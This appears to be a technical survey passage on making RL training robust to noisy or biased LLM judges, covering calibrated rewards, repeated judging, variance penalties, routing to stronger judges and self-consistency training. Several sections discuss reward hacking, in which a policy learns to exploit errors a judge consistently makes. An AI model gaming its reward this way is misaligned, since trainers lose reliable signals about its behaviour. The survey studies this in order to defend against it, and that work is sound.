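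Failure weighting can amplify a noisy judge's mistakes. If no response meets a criterion but the judge mistakenly passes one in eight, that pass gets nearly the largest possible weight. Failure weighting also does little to enforce a safety rule that the policy usually follows, since a criterion with a 90% pass rate gets a small weight even though the occasional violations still need correcting.

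Neither variance nor the failure rate measures how much harm a failure would do, so that information has to come from outside the group. MetaRubric assigns each criterion to one of four severity classes, from "nice to have" to "contraindication", and more severe classes get higher starting weights. Training adjusts these weights according to the policy's errors but limits the changes to preserve the checklist's priorities. A simpler precaution is to exclude vital criteria from the reweighting and enforce them with a separate rule, such as RLR3's zero reward for failing an essential criterion.

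If all eight answers omit the urgent advice, no weighting helps, because the criterion cancels out at any weight. The policy first has to produce at least one answer that passes. One way to get such an answer is to show the policy the checklist while it writes some of the answers. RuscaRL, a baseline in *RuACT* (2026), does this.

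## Using the judge's own uncertainty

DIVA gives a criterion more weight when its verdicts differ across the responses in a group. Other methods, also called "variance-aware", measure how much the scores for a single response differ when one judge reads it several times or several judges read it once each. In these methods, high variance is a reason to trust the reward less.

Suppose a judge scores two responses four times each. It gives the first a 6 every time and the second 3, 9, 4 and 8. Both average 6, but a single score for the second could have made it look like the best or worst response in its group. The sample variance is 0 for the first and 8.7 for the second. A training method can respond to high variance by getting a more reliable score, discounting the reward, or using another judge.

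### Probabilities instead of verdicts

The method that takes the least compute uses the probability that a yes-or-no judge assigns to yes as the reward, which needs no extra calls. If that probability is $p$, a sampled verdict worth 1 or 0 has a mean of $p$ and a variance of $p(1-p)$. Using $p$ itself keeps the mean and removes that variance. It also separates responses that would otherwise tie, since probabilities of 0.55 and 0.95 both usually lead to a yes. Some noise remains if the judge writes a critique before answering, because $p$ then depends on the sampled critique.

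The probability is a reliable measure of certainty only if it is calibrated. Of all the responses that get a probability of 0.8, about 80% should be correct. To measure this, researchers sort responses into bins by probability and compute the expected calibration error (ECE):

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\bar p_b - c_b\big|$$

Here $n_b$ of the $N$ responses fall in bin $b$, $\bar p_b$ is their average probability, and $c_b$ is the share that are correct.

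Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, tested such a reward in training. Their judge is a 26-billion-parameter language model with an added output layer that returns probabilities for a set of options and writes no text. It reads a maths problem and a solution, without the correct answer, and gives the probability that the final answer is right. The training code averages this over both orders of the two options and then corrects it:

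$$r = \sigma\big(a \cdot \text{logit}(p) + b\big), \qquad \text{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The researchers fitted $a = 1.036$ and $b = -0.556$ to 1,024 labelled answers from other models, then froze both numbers. These values convert a raw probability of 0.80 into a reward of 0.71. The paper describes the method as needing about a hundred labels. That many were enough in its tests on fixed answers, but the training runs used all 1,024.

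Qwen3-1.7B was trained for 100 updates with several rewards. The "ordinary readout" comes from the same underlying model, prompt and correction procedure, but uses the probabilities of the printed option letters.

| Reward | Accuracy on MATH-500 | ECE during training |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 72.2% | – |
| Random | 72.8% | – |
| Ordinary readout | 75.5% | 0.141 |
| Calibrated decision reward | 76.8% | 0.074 |
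| The correct answers | 76.9% | – |

The calibrated reward trained the policy as well as the correct answers did. The random reward barely helped, so the gain came from the judge's information. But halving the calibration error did not produce a clearly better policy than the ordinary readout did. The difference was 1.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to +3.1.

### Why a better reward helped only a little

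Part of the explanation is that underestimates shared by a whole group don't affect GRPO. Throughout training, the calibrated reward averaged 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy, while the ordinary readout averaged 0.09 to 0.13 below it.

Whether correct answers outrank wrong ones within a group matters more. When only one of eight answers was correct, the calibrated reward ranked it first 59.3% of the time and the ordinary readout 52.3%. But in 57% of groups the answers were all right or all wrong, so better ranking could not help. The probabilities in such groups still differ a little, which favours whichever answer the judge rates highest. Agnihotri and Kapoor left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so these differences stayed small.

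The gap between reward and accuracy didn't widen with either judge, and the researchers conclude that no reward hacking occurred. But the runs lasted only 100 updates, and hacking took longer than that to begin in the CHERRL instruction runs with planted biases.

The reward worked less well on hard problems. In a second experiment, the researchers trained for 50 updates on 1,758 problems that the untrained policy solved in at most three of eight attempts. They added partial credit to the reward for the share of a solution before its first error. If the judge gives an answer a 20% chance of being correct and places the first error 60% of the way through, the reward is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.44.

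On these problems, the judge's average probability was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. The policy reached 74.1% on MATH-500, compared with 75.3% when trained on the correct answers, though that difference could be due to chance. The judge had been slightly too cautious on the full set of problems but was overconfident on the hard ones, probably because the labels used for the correction came from problems of mixed difficulty.

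The experiment trained one small policy on mathematics alone, with one random seed. The judge wrote no critiques, so the results may not apply to judges that do. In Lee, Moon and colleagues' safety runs, training was steadiest with probability-based rewards for one policy but not for another.

### Averaging repeated calls

A judge that writes critiques can read each response $J$ times, and the training code can average the scores. If the random errors are independent with variance $\sigma^2$, and the judge overrates the response by $b$ on every reading, the expected squared error of the average is

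$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar s - q)^2\big] = b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{J}$$

More calls shrink the second term and leave the first unchanged. The table shows this for a group of eight responses with a judge noise of 0.6 points. It uses the formula from Zheng, Yang and colleagues for the chance that an advantage has the correct sign. The response being scored has a true quality 0.25 points below the group's average, so its advantage should be negative.

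| Calls per response | Calls for the group | Noise in the average | Correct sign, no bias | Correct sign if the judge overrates this response by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.60 | 67% | 37% |
| 4 | 32 | 0.30 | 81% | 25% |
| 16 | 128 | 0.15 | 96% | 9% |

Averaging 16 calls makes the update nearly always right if the judge is unbiased, but nearly always wrong if it has a bias of half a point. Noise gives some protection against bias because a noisy judge rewards an overrated response inconsistently, and averaging removes that noise.

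Each doubling of the calls also removes less noise than the one before. Going from one call to four removes three-quarters of the noise variance, and the next twelve calls remove less than a fifth of the original variance. In Hu and colleagues' training runs, averaging four scores per response still helped, though a larger group may be a remedy that takes less compute.

### Penalising uncertain rewards

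Repeated scores also give an estimate of $\sigma^2$ for each response, which the update can use directly. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, assume that the estimated reward $\hat R(x,y)$ equals the true reward plus a normal error with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2(x,y)$.

Let $d(y)$ be the change in the probability of response $y$. The estimated gain from all the changes is $\sum_y \hat R(y)\,d(y)$. Its mean is the true gain, and if the errors are independent its variance is $\sum_y \sigma^2(y)\,d(y)^2$. A cautious method subtracts a multiple $c$ of the standard deviation:

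$$\sum_y \hat R(y)\,d(y) - c\sqrt{\sum_y \sigma^2(y)\,d(y)^2}$$

This discourages large changes to responses whose rewards are uncertain. For language models, the researchers use a version that fits existing training code. They take the usual KL penalty and multiply each response's term by its variance:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\hat R(x,y) - \beta\,\sigma^2(x,y)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]$$

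Here $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. Maximising $J$ while keeping the probabilities summed to one gives

$$\pi(y\mid x) = \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{\hat R(x,y)-\lambda}{\beta\,\sigma^2(x,y)} - 1\right)$$

where $\lambda$ is the number that makes the sum come out right. A response becomes more likely only if its reward exceeds $\lambda + \beta\sigma^2$, so an uncertain reward has to clear a higher bar. Suppose $\lambda$ is 6 and $\beta$ is 1, and two responses both score 7. The one with a variance of 0.5 becomes 2.7 times as likely, and the one with a variance of 2 falls to 0.6 times its old probability. The paper's own formula omits $\lambda$, which can't be exact, because adding a point to every reward would then change the best policy.

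If every reward is equally uncertain, the method reduces to an ordinary KL penalty. In a simulation in *Towards Reliable Alignment* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2024), the penalty cut the standard deviation of the results from 0.13 to 0.04 when the variances ranged from 3 to 100, but only from 0.14 to 0.12 when they ranged from 70 to 100.

### Eighty runs of each kind

Banerjee and colleagues trained 80 policies with the ordinary penalty and 80 with the variance-aware one for each of seven pairings of a policy and a reward source. A claim about stability needs this kind of repetition. The last two columns show how many policies ended up below the starting model's average.

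| Policy and reward source | Variance between runs, ordinary | Variance-aware | Worse than the start, ordinary | Variance-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ten scalar reward heads | 0.076 | 0.012 | 29% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.13 | 0.04 | 48% | 41% |
| Mistral-7B, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.18 | 0.02 | 36% | 7% |
| Mistral-7B, DeepSeek-V3 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 18% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.05 | 0.02 | 29% | 24% |
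| Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.09 | 0.02 | 39% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, DeepSeek-V3 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 29% | 24% |

In every pairing, the variance-aware runs varied less from one another, but the average result did not differ detectably. The penalty therefore made bad runs rarer without making the typical policy better.

The GPT-2 pairing is the most convincing because a separate, larger reward model graded the policies. But its training rewards came from a scalar reward model, not a generative judge. The ten reward heads are small output layers on one shared, frozen network, so any error in that network affects all ten and doesn't show up as variance between them.

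The other six pairings did use generative judges, but in an artificial way. The judge read a text of at most 32 tokens and returned a range for how a diverse population might rate its style. The training code drew the reward at random from that range. The midpoint counted as the true reward, so the judge could not be biased. The listed learning rate for the Qwen runs is also only about three billionths, which should hardly change the policy. These pairings show that the penalty handles added noise, but they don't test whether it helps with a judge's actual mistakes.

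### Asking a stronger judge

If a reward is uncertain, a second opinion may be worth more than a discount. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, combined a fast preference model with DeepSeek-R1, a slower judge that reasons in writing. The preference model has 8 billion parameters and compares two responses without writing anything. It returns an estimated difference in reward and an uncertainty $u$, which grows as the pair becomes less like its training data. The routing rule is simple:

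$$\tilde p(y_i,y_j) = \begin{cases} \text{the preference model's difference} & \text{if } u \le \bar u \\ \text{DeepSeek-R1's verdict} & \text{if } u > \bar u \end{cases}$$

The threshold $\bar u$ sets how many pairs go to DeepSeek-R1. A response's advantage is its average difference from the others in its group. The method deliberately leaves out a second kind of uncertainty, which arises when people would disagree about a familiar pair, because a stronger judge can't resolve their disagreement.

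On RM-Bench, a benchmark of 11,943 comparisons, the preference model alone was right 68.0% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 88.1%. Sending DeepSeek-R1 the 44% of pairs on which the preference model was most uncertain raised accuracy to 81.9%, while sending the same number at random raised it to 77.1%. But on the hard comparisons, where the worse response has the more attractive style, routing by uncertainty reached only 65.3%, compared with 78.9% when DeepSeek-R1 judged every pair. About 40% of the possible improvement was in pairs on which the preference model was confident but wrong.

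Xu and colleagues also used the system to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with four responses per prompt. The table shows win rates on Arena-Hard, where the untrained policy scored 24.5%.

| Share of pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Most uncertain pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1% | – |
| About 6.5% | 28.9% | 26.5% |
| About 9% | 28.9% | 27.7% |
| About 18% | 29.8% | 28.5% |

Routing by uncertainty did best each time, but repeated runs might not reproduce the margins. Sending a few random pairs to the better judge produced worse policies than sending none. That may be chance, or it may come from mixing two scales, since the training code turns each of DeepSeek-R1's preferences into a score difference that implies near certainty. The researchers did not train a policy with DeepSeek-R1 judging every pair, so it is unknown how much the confident errors hurt training.

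The second judge has to be better than the first. Lee, Moon and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the second judge when Jev was uncertain, but it did not reliably stabilize their runs.

### Training a judge to agree with itself

The methods so far accept the judge's inconsistency and work around it. ConsistRM, from Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsistRM*, trains it away. For each pair of responses, the judge writes eight critiques and verdicts, where −1 prefers the first response and +1 the second. The training code then forms a label from the judge's own answers:

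$$\hat y^{(n)} = \text{sign}\big(s_{\text{now}} + s_{\text{past}}\big)$$

$s_{\text{now}}$ is the average of the eight verdicts, and $s_{\text{past}}$ is the average of the labels from earlier passes. A verdict receives +1 if it matches the label and −1 if it doesn't. If five of the eight verdicts prefer the second response, $s_{\text{now}}$ is +0.25, but the label would still be −1 if the earlier labels averaged −0.5. A matching verdict receives an extra 0.1 if its critique is among those most similar in meaning to the rest.

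ConsistRM raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-8B on five benchmarks for judges from 70.9% to 73.5%. Training on human labels gave 72.5%, and training on the current majority alone gave 71.7%. Across four models, ConsistRM beat training on human labels by about 1.3 points. However, the researchers did use human labels to first remove the pairs that the model already judged correctly eight times out of eight.

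Consistent critiques can still be wrong. The share of correct labels rose from 80% to 91.5% over 320 updates, so agreement was a good guide to correctness on these pairs. When the label was wrong, training rewarded the judge for repeating a mistake. Retraining without the wrongly labeled pairs changed the average benchmark score only from 73.5% to 73.3%, which suggests that those mistakes did little harm.

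Similarity between critiques seemed to carry some information, because rewarding the least similar critiques instead lowered a smaller judge's average on two benchmarks from 68.2% to 65.8%. Rewarding the judge for high confidence in its own tokens lowered the average to about 65.5%. Liang and colleagues attribute this drop to reward hacking, in which the judge learned to be confident in wrong answers.

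All of this evidence comes from benchmarks, and Liang and colleagues did not train a policy with the judge. The judge is consistently wrong on about 9% of comparisons. These errors would matter more in training, because a policy could learn to produce the kinds of responses that the judge gets wrong.

### Separating quality from uncertainty

A reward model can also learn to predict its own variance. In a Gaussian reward model, each response has a mean reward $r$ and a standard deviation $s$, and the chance that people prefer the first of two responses is

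$$\Phi\left(\frac{r_1-r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\right)$$

Doubling every $r$ and $s$ leaves this unchanged, so preferences alone can't determine the size of the variance. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) solves this by adding two labels per response, for whether it exceeds a low and a high quality threshold. If a response has an 84% chance of exceeding a low threshold of 4 and a 16% chance of exceeding a high threshold of 7, then the thresholds lie one standard deviation on either side of the mean, so $r$ is 5.5 and $s$ is 1.5.

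A cautious reward can then use a low quantile instead of the mean, such as $r - s$, which is 4.0 here. When the researchers used this reward to pick the best of several responses, lower quantiles led to responses that a 13-billion-parameter reference model rated higher. In reinforcement learning, the reference score held up with the two extra labels but soon fell with a Gaussian model that lacked them. These are scalar reward models, and language-model judges only supplied some of the threshold labels. The variance of these models also reflects disagreement among people more than noise in a judge.

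### When the judge is sure and wrong

Every method here treats a stable or confident score as a sign of accuracy, which is often right for ordinary responses. But reinforcement learning searches for responses with high rewards, and these methods don't detect a response that the judge always overrates. Its probability is high, further calls give similar scores, its variance penalty is close to zero, and a router would not send it to another judge. A variance penalty can even make the search more efficient, because it discourages the policy from exploiting errors the judge makes only sometimes, but not errors it always makes.

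Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge gave some coding answers an uncorrected probability above 0.9 of being right, but only 74% of them were, probably because a model that reads code without running it misses rare cases. Majority voting can even reinforce such confident errors, as Zhao and colleagues found with empty answers.

Using several judges helps only if they don't make the same error, and cautious ways of combining their scores can fail when most of the judges are wrong. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) simulated eight judges for maths problems, with six, three or one of the judges having the correct answer. Rewarding the lowest of the eight scores, or their mean minus their standard deviation, was less robust than the paper's own method, which takes the range of possible rewards into account during training.

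The cautious reward can score a correct answer below one that every judge rejects. If three of eight judges accept the correct answer, its mean score is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.48, so its cautious reward is about −0.11. An answer that all eight reject gets 0.

How much the experiments reveal about confident errors depends on what graded the trained policies:

| Method | Source of the training reward | Independent check on the policy |
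|---|---|---|
| Calibrated probabilities | Language model that writes no text | Correct answers |
| Averaged scores (Hu and colleagues) | Generative judge | Another judge, on Arena-Hard v2 |
| Variance penalty, GPT-2 | Scalar reward heads | Larger scalar reward model |
| Variance penalty, six other pairings | Random draws from a generative judge's range | None |
| Routing | Scalar preference model and a generative judge | Other judges, on chat benchmarks |
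| ConsistRM | No policy trained | – |
| Two-threshold labels | Scalar reward model | Larger scalar reward model |

Only the experiment in the first row includes a check that no persuasive response can fool, and that experiment ran for at most 100 updates. None of the experiments planted a repeatable error in the judge, as CHERRL does, to test whether using the judge's uncertainty slows or speeds up the policy's discovery of that error.

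New labels can reduce the overconfidence. Agnihotri and Kapoor used 100 labelled coding answers to lower their judge's calibration error on code from 0.142 to 0.090, and they propose doing the same for hard maths problems. During training, labels would be most useful for the current policy's highest-scoring responses, because a correction fitted to older answers may not hold for those the policy has just learned to write.
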